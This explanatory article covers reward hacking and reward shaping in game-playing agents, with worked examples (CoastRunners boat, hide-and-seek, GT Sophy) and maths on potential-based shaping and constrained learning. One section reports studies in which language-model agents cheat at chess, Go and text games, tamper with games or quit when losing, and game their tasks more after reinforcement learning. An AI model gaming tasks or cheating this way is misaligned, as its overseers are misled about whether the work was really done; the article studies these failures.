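# Reward shaping and human-like play as constraints on game-playing agents

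## Winning, intended play and exploits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Games suit it well because they run quickly on a computer and usually have a score or a winner. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and poker, but they have also found ways of winning or scoring that their designers did not want. Designers have tried to prevent this by adding rewards for conduct and style, by learning a reward from people's judgements, and by penalising play that differs from that of humans.

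### Agents, rewards and winning

Noughts and crosses is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The *agent* is the program that plays, say, crosses. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, given as a probability for each action in each situation: on an empty board it might take the centre six times in ten and each of the four corners one time in ten. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each move, and the *return* is the total it collects over a game. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

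$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and training adjusts the policy so that the average return goes up.

The simplest scheme gives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, an agent that wins 70 games in 100 has an average return of 0.7, so raising the average return means winning more often. A reward like this, which depends only on the result, is a *win-rate reward*. Because a draw is worth no more than a loss, the agent will give up a certain draw for a one-in-fifty chance of winning. The designer can make the agent more cautious by giving −1 for a loss. With discounting, a quick win is worth more than a slow one.

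The agent also needs an opponent. In *self-play* it plays copies of itself, which improve as it does. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by learning systems, quotes David Silver's account of the training. Over 40 days the program rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which human players now study. Self-play makes no reference to how people play, so an agent trained by it will follow a human convention only where the convention happens to win.

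### What designers want and what they write down

*Intended play* is the behaviour the designers wanted, including what they never wrote into the reward or the rules. An *exploit* is a way of getting reward or victory that they did not intend and would reject if they saw it. An unintended move is therefore not an exploit if the designers welcome it. In 2016, for example, an earlier program, AlphaGo, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that was so unconventional that some onlookers suspected the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo's designers had not intended the move, but they were delighted with it.

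The rules of a game do not fully specify intended play, because people write them for other people. The usual rules of noughts and crosses set no limit on thinking time, since no one expects a player to spend a year on a move. Human players fill such gaps with common sense and manners, but Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent is bound only by what the programmers implemented.

A high score does not show that an agent is playing a game as intended. In the dungeon game NetHack, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back up. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for doing it would have nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed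 monsters there.

### The boat that never needed to finish

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible. However, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The team had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing because they assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

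The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The learning had worked, but the combination of the reward and the map caused the problem. If the targets had been elsewhere, or if there had been no lagoon, the same reward would probably have produced something like a race. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without considering the environment it applies to.

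Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. An agent could learn from demonstrations by people, nearly all of whom try to finish the course, so the agent would try to finish too. People could rate the agent's attempts or share the controls with it, and very little of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward from them, which would favor finishing because that is the usual goal of racing games. They acknowledged two ways this last approach could fail. An agent trained on many racing games where leaving the road carries a small penalty may treat it as equally minor in a setting where the consequences are serious. And if a neural network infers the reward, it may assign high rewards to situations that correspond to no sensible goal.

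The CoastRunners score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable reward that stands in for what the designers want. *Reward hacking* means scoring high on a proxy while doing badly at what it stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea an exact form. Write J for the average return of a policy. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

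$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In CoastRunners, π finishes the race and π′ circles the lagoon.

Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Suppose a household robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values all three equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A reward for the attic alone does, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. But Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are free of hacking only if they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. In all other cases, some change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other.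 The theorem doesn't show whether training would find such a change, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

A win-rate reward is exact about winning. It becomes a proxy as soon as the designers want anything besides wins.

### Three kinds of exploit

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the fault lies in the reward or the learning environment, and call the boundary fuzzy. Games with opponents need a third category, for tactics that exploit no fault but that people still do not want to face.

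*Exploits of the reward function.* The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to leave those units alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot again. CoastRunners and the NetHack competition also provide examples of reward exploits, which designers can fix by changing what earns reward.

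*Exploits of a bug in the game program.* Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with movable boxes, walls and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden and seekers for finding them. That reward was sound, but the program needed repair. The physics let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, so seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelters. Hiders discovered that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the outer wall and disappear.

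Some exploits beat an opponent with tactics that are legal but unwelcome. In a fighting game, for example, one player might corner the other and repeat a single throw until the round ends. The winner has earned the win and the program has worked as written, but the loser may well not want another game. The designers can change the rules for everyone or start rewarding the agent for how it plays.

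Whether using a bug in a game counts as an exploit depends on who set the task. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, often use bugs to pass through walls, and their communities commonly rank runs with and without such glitches separately. A studio wants an agent to use these glitches if it is training the agent to test its game, but not if it is training the agent to race against customers.

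Endless pausing is harder to classify. An agent about to lose might press pause and never resume. The pause button works as designed, so there is no bug. If a loss gives −1 and an unfinished game gives 0, pausing is the best move available, and the reward is at fault. If a win gives 1 and anything else gives 0, the agent gains nothing by pausing. If the opponent is a person and the program awards the game to whoever stays longest, pausing wins games by wearing the opponent out. A time limit would prevent all of this, and could be described as a change to either the program or the rules.

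Agents can also find a tactic that is dull but unbeatable. In an early version of hide-and-seek, the play area had no boundary. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards behind it forever, and the seekers never caught them. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues classify this case as a flaw in the environment, but acknowledge that it could equally be classified as a flaw in the reward. They make the same point about another StarCraft result, in which the agents ran out of the zone they were meant to control so that the game's built-in computer player would take over and fight for them. They count this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers changed the boundary, but it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving.

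So the headings describe repairs at least as much as faults. They are still useful because different repairs fix different problems. Designers can patch a bug once they have seen it, though in hide-and-seek the agents began box surfing after the designers had added walls. When a tactic is legal but unwelcome, there is no bug to patch, so designers have to give some indication of how they want the game played.

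### Language models told to win

The examples so far come from agents trained only on their game. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including writing about fair play. Developers now run these models as agents, giving them tools and a task described in words, and an instruction to win replaces the win-rate reward.

Many current agents cheat. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine agents play chess or Go from favourable positions and gave them an opportunity to cheat, though the instructions described the task as a test of playing ability. Two agents never cheated, one cheated in every episode, and the rest fell in between. Passing shows only that an agent declined the opportunities planted in the test. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built shortcuts into 21 text games and found that twelve models used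 them in about one run in six on average. In closer tests on a few of the games, most models cheated more as the game got harder. Most of this behaviour resembles exploiting bugs, except that the weakness is in the files and services around the game, which older kinds of agent could not access.

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect whether agents follow the rules. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described an unwinnable position in noughts and crosses to three models and asked what they would do. When told simply to win, they nearly always chose a legal move. When told that they always find a creative way to win, they proposed tampering with the game about three times in four. When told that they never even consider a losing move, they quit in more than half of the runs, much like the pausing agent. The models could not act on their answers, but Phan and colleagues found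 a similar effect in games that agents actually played. They repeated an earlier chess test with one sentence changed, so that the prompt no longer asked the agent to beat the best chess programs in existence. Cheating fell from 90 to 15 percent of episodes for one model and from 30 percent to none for another, though the samples were small, at twenty episodes each. They suggest that an impossible demand leaves an agent unclear about what is expected of it. If so, some of what such tests record as cheating results from a failure to convey intended play.

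Telling agents not to cheat works unevenly. Across all of CheatBench's tasks, most of them outside games, adding "Don't cheat!" nearly eliminated cheating in one agent, but another still cheated more than half the time. On machine-learning tasks, *BAITBENCH* (2026) recorded reward hacking in 57 percent of runs, and instructions that stressed valid results lowered that rate by only about six percentage points.

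Training by reward seems to be part of the cause. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in eight settings that were not games. The trained model exploited its instructions more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. It is less clear whether more capable models are worse in general. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark built on games, stronger models generally picked up more from an accidental leak of hidden information, but Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, found mixed evidence across many tests. He also found no remedy that holds up as capabilities grow.

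### The combined objective

A designer who wants an agent to win in an acceptable manner can put more than winning into the quantity it maximises. In general form:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{win}}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{style}}] - \beta\,D(\pi, \pi_{\text{human}})$$

𝔼 is an average over the games that policy π plays, and R_win is the win-rate reward. R_style rewards how the agent plays. Designers either write it by hand or learn it from people's choices between clips of play, in which case it is called a *preference reward*. D measures how far the agent's policy departs from π_human, a policy usually copied from recorded human games. Designers also choose the weights λ and β. The agent is trained only to win if both are zero, and a very large β makes it imitate people, including their mistakes. Two of the remedies that Clark and Amodei proposed for the boat appear here,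 human feedback in R_style and demonstrations in π_human.

Potential-based shaping, a well-known form of added reward, can speed up learning but leaves the best policy unchanged, including any exploits. The terms in the formula, by contrast, are meant to change the best policy, and how much they do so depends on the weights. Suppose a stalling tactic raises an agent's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. The agent does better without the tactic only if the lost style reward and the penalty for departing from human play add up to more than 0.3. If they add up to 0.2, the best policy is to stall. To set the weights properly, the designers would need to know roughly how much an exploit raises the chance of winning, and they can only guess this for an exploit nobody has seen yet.

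## Reward shaping: what an added term can and cannot change

Designers add extra reward terms either to help an agent learn faster or to change what it ends up doing. Both practices are called *reward shaping*. A term that is guaranteed not to change the optimal behavior is safe to add for faster learning, but the same guarantee makes it little use for changing the agent's final behavior.

### Rewards that arrive late

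An agent rewarded only for the result has to reach a good result by chance before it can learn from it. Suppose a boat race takes at least 20 steps, and at each step only one of four moves keeps the boat on the shortest route. An agent moving at random would follow that route about once in a trillion attempts. Longer routes also reach the finish, but then the agent has trouble telling which of its many moves earned the reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives the example of football, where a player gets credit or blame only after a goal and so learns very slowly what to do in all the situations that come before one.

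Intermediate rewards give an agent feedback before it finishes the task. An agent steering a boat, for example, finds out at once whether a move was good if it gets a small reward for each step towards the finish. But the agent may collect these rewards instead of doing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

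Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the mistake with a row of positions and a goal at the end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, the agent can collect more reward by going back and forth than by ever reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

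### Payments that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and its potential might be a rough measure of how close the boat is to finishing. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

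$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor. This is *potential-based shaping*.

To see what the extra payments come to, follow a game through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, and discount each payment in the usual way:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_{N-1})]$$

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

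$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The game always starts in s₀, so the policy can't affect Φ(s₀). The other term, γᴺΦ(s_N), shrinks to zero if the game goes on forever, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the game ends, the term is zero because the designer sets the final state's potential to zero. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) for every policy. A policy that beat another by 5 before shaping still beats it by 5, so the best policy doesn't change.

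When the starting state is random, the shift is the average potential of the starting states, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) sets out. The shift is still the same for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the existing rewards, any other form of added reward for moving between states changes the best policy in some game. Other forms can still leave the best policy unchanged in particular games. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews several, including a scheme that gives the agent bonuses for exploring and takes all of them back by the end of the episode.

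The choice of potential affects only how fast the agent learns. The ideal potential for each state is the return that the best policy can get from there, which would leave the agent almost nothing to learn. Designers usually don't know those returns before training, so in practice they guess. For a grid in which each move succeeded 80 percent of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

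### Final states and other players

Shaping can change which outcome an agent prefers if final states have nonzero potentials. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, each one move away. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a potential of zero, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or roughly 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero makes it prefer the second. Grześ points out that final potentials must also be zero when a program cuts games off after a fixed number of steps, because the state the agent is in at the cutoff is then the final one.

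With several players, there is usually no single best policy, because each player's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the proof to this setting, showing that potential-based shaping neither creates nor removes equilibria. Lu and colleagues proved that this holds even when each player has a different potential. Grześ showed that the potential of final states matters here as well. In a two-step game for two agents, placing a large potential on an outcome with a reward of −10 created a new equilibrium that led to that outcome.

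A different sort of term can change which strategies are in equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, cooperating yields 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator, and 5 rather than 2 against a defector, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. But *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that this change puts the players in a different game.

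### A race with a respawning buoy

A stripped-down version of CoastRunners, the boat race in which an agent circled for points, makes the limits of shaping easy to calculate. The discount factor is 0.99. Finishing pays 10 and takes 20 steps. Near the start is a buoy that pays 1 when the boat hits it and reappears in time for the boat to hit it every 4 steps. The boat can finish, or it can circle for ever:

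$$\text{finish: } 10\times 0.99^{20} \approx 8.2 \qquad\quad \text{circle: } 0.99^4+0.99^8+\dots = \frac{0.99^4}{1-0.99^4} \approx 24.4$$

Circling is worth about three times as much.

Suppose the designer adds a potential that rises towards the finish, and each lap of the circle takes the boat from its starting position at potential 2 through 3, 4 and 3 and back to 2. The four added rewards are 0.97, 0.96, −1.03 and −1.02. The first two are positive because the boat is heading towards the finish, but the discounted sum for the lap is about −0.08. Over endless laps the sum is −2, which is minus the starting potential. A boat that finishes also gets −2 in total from shaping. Circling is now worth 22.4 and finishing 6.2, so the gap is still 16.2.

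The γ in the shaping term has to match the one the agent learns with. If the designer leaves it out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the lap produces a net gain of 0.04, or about 1 over endless laps, which is a small error in this example. *SAT-MARL* (2020), which trained several agents together, used 1.0 in the shaping and 0.95 in most of the learning, and judged the practical effect negligible in its case.

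### Why harmless shaping cannot forbid an exploit

The race allows the general argument to be set out one premise at a time.

1. Under the original reward, circling has a higher return than finishing.
2. A potential-based term changes the return of every policy by the same amount.
3. So circling still has the higher return after shaping, whatever potential the designer chooses.
4. To make finishing the better policy by means of an added reward, the designer needs a term that changes the two returns by different amounts, and so changes which policy is best.
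5. Such a term gives the agent something new to maximise or avoid, and it may do so in ways the designer did not intend.

The first four steps are arithmetic, and the fifth is only a claim that trouble is possible. But Skalse and colleagues' result on hackable rewards gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. They show that, except in trivial cases, two rewards are free of hacking only if they rank all policies the same way. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it keeps the original reward's ranking of policies, and for the same reason it can't correct the original reward.

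Collision penalties in the racing game Gran Turismo are the kind of term described in step 4. In the toy race, the obvious choice is a penalty for every step the boat spends on the water, since circling never ends. Suppose the boat can also crash on its first step, which ends the race with no reward.

| Policy | Original reward | With potential-based shaping | With a charge of 0.25 per step | With a charge of 0.5 per step |
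|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 8.2 | 6.2 | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| Circle for ever | 24.4 | 22.4 | −0.6 | −25.6 |
| Crash at once | 0 | −2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

A penalty of 0.25 makes finishing the boat's best option. A penalty of 0.5 stops the circling, but then the boat does best by crashing as soon as it can. Finishing beats both circling and crashing only when the penalty is between about 0.20 and 0.47. That range is easy to find here because the table lists everything the boat can do, but in a real game the designer has no such list.

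### Learners that never reach the best policy

The theorem is about the best policy, but real agents often don't find it. Bahrpeyma stresses that the theorem leaves open how an agent behaves before it reaches that policy, and shaping that is harmless in theory can greatly change that behavior.

The effect of potential-based shaping is clearest in agents that keep a table of *Q-values*, estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this shaping makes the same updates to its table as an agent without shaping whose initial table includes the potentials. Under many common ways of choosing actions, the two agents behave identically. The shaping therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good, which experience gradually corrects.

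If the potentials are high along the direct route, that first guess may be enough for the boat to head for the finish, collect its 10 and settle on that route without learning that the buoy comes back. The designers would then get the race they wanted even though the reward still favours circling. The theory is an even less exact guide with neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding the same constant to every potential measurably improved the shaping, although in theory it should make no difference.

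In games with several equilibria, this steering may outlast training, since harmless shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested shaping on KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, using potentials that encouraged players to keep their distance from teammates or take on particular roles.

The reply is weak because it relies on the agent not having found the buoy. Longer training or better exploration may lead the agent to find it, and nothing in the shaped reward would then keep the boat away from it. A badly chosen potential could also lead the boat to the buoy sooner. This kind of steering may well be good enough for a studio that trains one agent, watches it play and ships that version, but it gives no assurance about the next version.

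### Constraints in place of penalties

When a designer does want to change the best policy, the usual method is a weighted penalty for each kind of bad conduct. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021), from the game publisher Ubisoft's research lab La Forge, tested how hard it is to find the weights. An agent had to cross a small arena to a goal while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90 percent of the time, stay out of lava 99 percent of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99 percent of the time. The researchers trained an agent on every combination of seven weights per penalty, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

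With the marker alone, every weight produced an agent that met the requirement, and many of these also navigated well. With marker and lava together, 2 of 49 runs produced a good agent that met both requirements. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did. The agent ignored the requirements when the weights were too low and neglected the goal when they were too high.

Their alternative is *constrained reinforcement learning*. The designer writes a cost for each kind of conduct and a limit on it, and the agent maximises its main return among the policies that stay within the limits:

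$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k \ \text{ for each } k$$

Here J_R is the average return from the main reward, J_{C_k} is the average total of cost k, and d_k is the limit on it. Roy and colleagues allow only costs that are 1 when the agent is engaged in a given behavior and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends on that behavior, so a designer can write "in lava at most 1 percent of the time" without knowing the scale of the rewards.

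During training, the agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big).$$

Each λ_k is a weight on one constraint. The program raises the weight while the agent breaks the constraint and lowers it once the agent complies, though never below zero. At any given moment the agent is still learning from weighted penalties, but the designer does not have to guess the weights in advance.

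The basic method needed two additions. The first was to scale the constraint weights to add up to 1, because a constraint's weight keeps growing while the agent fails to satisfy it. To provoke this growth, the researchers forbade the agent ever to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced the rule with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Without the scaling, learning had collapsed by then. The second addition was needed when they imposed five constraints at once, including new limits on speed and time off the ground. The agent obeyed all five but failed completely to reach the goal. The researchers then added a constraint that it succeed in 99 percent of episodes, and let that constraint's weight also strengthen the main reward. The agent then satisfied every constraint and reached the goal. It also managed four constraints on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and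 jump-pads, after up to 50 million steps of training.

The comparison with penalties is slightly uneven because each run in the search over weights lasted 3 million steps, while the runs with five constraints lasted 10 million. Still, a single run that sets its own weights is clearly more promising than a search of 343 runs that all fail.

Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021), in *Acting with Style*, proposed a similar arrangement with the roles reversed. The designer sets a minimum level of task performance, and a scheduler maximises the style reward while keeping performance above that level, as in "finish the level in 30 seconds and drive as recklessly as possible". They argue that designers can reason about 30 seconds, whereas a style reward worth twice the task reward has no inherent meaning.

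Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. This seems unfair to Roy and colleagues about weights, since their program sets them, but it is right about constraints. Roy and colleagues warn that arbitrary cost functions can lead to unforeseen behaviour, which is one reason they restrict the form of the costs. The restricted form still leaves gaps, because they average each cost over a batch of recent steps. An agent could meet a 1 percent limit on time in lava by touching it briefly in every game, or by standing in it for one whole game in a hundred.

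The boat can get round a constraint as well. Suppose it must finish 99 percent of its races, and a race may last 200 steps. It can satisfy the constraint by circling for 180 steps and then heading for the finish line, for a return of about 21.7, compared with 8.2 for going straight there. A time limit of 30 steps allows only two laps, and the return falls to 9.4. A limit of 23 steps rules out laps, but a boat that lost four steps avoiding a collision would also miss it.

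## Rewarding conduct and style: Gran Turismo and Horizon Forbidden West

In the toy boat race, a moderate penalty stopped the circling and a larger one made the boat crash immediately. Researchers at Sony faced the same problem on a much larger scale when they trained GT Sophy, an agent that raced champion drivers in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport in 2021. The agent had to be fast while respecting racing etiquette, which nobody has fully written down.

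### A norm with referees

In organised Gran Turismo races, officials called stewards review each incident and decide which driver, if any, deserves a penalty. The game then forces the penalised car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that a little accidental contact is common and acceptable. The rules on everything else are ambiguous, and stewards weigh the context, such as how the contact affects the cars over the next few moments.

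No steward judges collisions while an agent is training. The game reports when two cars touch, but not who was at fault or whether the contact was bad enough to punish. In racing, unlike chess or Go, one player's mistake can also bring a penalty on another. If a driver brakes a fraction of a second early for a corner, the car behind may run into them, and the stewards may penalise the driver who hit them.

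One reviewer of the paper said in Nature's *Peer Review File* that etiquette seemed to mean only that certain collisions are not allowed, and recommended cutting the discussion of it. The researchers replied that which collisions are allowed depends on context, and that an agent penalised too heavily avoids passing. The reviewer had a point about the reward, though, because the final version's only terms for etiquette were collision penalties.

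### The reward terms

GT Sophy's reward at each step was a weighted sum of the terms below. The researchers tuned the weights by hand for each of the three tracks. Here *l* is the car's position along the centre line of the track, *v* is its speed, and a prime marks the value after the step. The number *c*ᵢ is 1 if the agent is touching opponent *i* and 0 otherwise.

| Term | Reward for one step | Where it applies |
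|---|---|---|
| Progress | $l' - l$ | Only while the car is on the course |
| Off course | −(extra time off course) × $v'^2$ | All tracks, but with $v'$ unsquared at Sarthe |
| Wall contact | −(extra time touching a wall) × $v'^2$ | All tracks |
| Tyre slip | A penalty for tyres sliding in a direction they don't point | Not at Sarthe |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, minus metres lost | Opponents up to 20 m behind or 40 m ahead |
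| Any collision | −1 if $c'_i = 1$ for any opponent | All tracks |
| Rear-end collision | $-\sum_i c'_i \, \lVert \mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{v}'_i \rVert^2$ over opponents in front | All tracks |
| Unsporting collision | −1 for a collision that fits a list of likely faults | Sarthe only |

None of these terms rewards finishing first. Progress and passing are proxies for winning, and progress alone was a poor one. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect a steady reward without risking a crash. The passing term rewards overtaking and takes reward away when an opponent gains ground, so the agent gains nothing by dropping back and passing again.

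Even so, the passing term may have caused problems. The agent acted ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.9896, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about a third of its value. J. Christian Gerdes, another reviewer, noticed that in one race three GT Sophy cars running close together had fallen behind the leaders. He suspected that badly timed attempts to pass each other had slowed them, whereas an experienced driver would have followed the car in front and caught up with the pack.

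The unsporting-collision term penalizes the agent for rear-ending or sideswiping another car on a straight, and for any collision in a curve unless the opponent hit the agent from behind. The researchers added it for the Circuit de la Sarthe, the track of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, where cars exceed 300 km/h. Raising the general collision penalty there had only made the agent very timid.

### Attempts at a collision penalty

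Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several collision terms that failed before the researchers arrived at these three. In the first tests against drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, the agent lost reward for every collision, including those its opponents caused. It sometimes braked too cautiously near other cars and gave way when they approached. An opponent who noticed could have exploited this by pushing towards the agent until it moved.

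To see the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove round the track alone.

Sony AI next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The team considered training a classifier to assign blame, but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand, drawing on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. Under every variation they tried, the agent found ways to hit opponents without being penalised. Sony AI doesn't describe the loopholes, but one could be a rule that always blames the car behind, which would let an agent brake sharply in front of an opponent without penalty.

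Just over a week before the first public event, in July 2021, the agents raced Polyphony Digital's drivers in an internal test. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The feedback was that officials would disqualify the agents from the real event.

In the week that remained, the researchers changed the reward, trained a new batch of agents and picked the best ones. The new reward included a small penalty for any contact. It also included the rear-end penalty, which grows with the square of the difference in speed, and, at Sarthe, the penalty for unsporting collisions. The small penalty closed the loopholes because an agent couldn't avoid it by changing how a collision happened, so the larger penalties no longer had to cover every case. A collision could still benefit the agent if it gained more reward than the small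 penalty took away, so this protection depended on the small penalty's weight.

Wurman and colleagues later tested the collision penalties by training some agents without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties at all. These agents raced in teams of four against copies of the final GT Sophy at Sarthe. Removing more of the penalties made the agents markedly more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. This test is better evidence for the broad penalty than the events of that last week, when several things changed at once.

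### Two events against champions

At the July event, four GT Sophy cars raced four of the best Gran Turismo drivers in the world on three tracks. The human drivers won by 86 points to 70. The agents received two collision infractions and one warning, and the human drivers received one infraction.

The agent was also still too timid. The researchers told the reviewers that it had once slowed down at Sarthe and moved over to let a human driver pass. Because the agent could be too rough in some situations and too timid in others, uniformly raising or lowering its collision penalties would have fixed one fault but worsened the other.

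The researchers then enlarged the network, changed some of the rewards and inputs, and improved the training scenarios and opponents. GT Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 points to 52. Wurman and colleagues report that in the Sarthe race, which had the most incidents, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. By this count it raced much better than before but no more cleanly, although three races per event are far too few to be sure. The researchers had also tried to prevent passing attempts in Sarthe's final chicane, a tight sequence of bends, by switching off the passing reward and doubling the penalty for leaving the course there. The agent still tried to pass there and got a penalty.

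### Skill, opponents and selection

The final reward penalised every contact, as the first one had, but the agent was no longer so cautious. One reason the researchers give is that it had become better at driving near other cars. A more skilful driver collides less often, so the same penalty does less to deter it from passing. Suppose a successful pass earns 1 point and a collision loses 10. A driver who hits the other car in one attempt out of five loses 2 points per attempt on average, for a gain of at most 1, and does better to stay back. A driver who hits it in one attempt out of fifty loses only 0.2 on average, and should try to pass.

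Part of this improvement came from giving the agent better information about other cars. An early version sensed them through virtual rays that measured the distance to the nearest car in each direction. The rays didn't show whether a car was speeding up or slowing down, and they could miss a car that was between two of them. The final version received lists of the cars ahead and behind, with the position, velocity and acceleration of each.

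The other reason was the choice of training opponents. Plain self-play worked badly because copies of GT Sophy don't brake early or make small errors the way people do. An agent that had raced only copies of itself was unprepared for such behavior and liable to run into the back of a human driver.

Sony AI measured how much the choice of opponents in training mattered by training five agents from scratch against each of three groups. Each agent then raced in a team of four against four copies of the October GT Sophy. A score of 19.5 points would be a tie.

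- Agents that had trained only against the game's built-in drivers got middling scores and caused many collisions. These opponents varied too little for the agents to learn how to deal with other kinds of driver.
- Agents that had trained against earlier, accident-prone agents avoided other cars and were not very competitive. They had learned that being near another car usually led to a crash.
- Agents that had trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents did best on both points and collisions.

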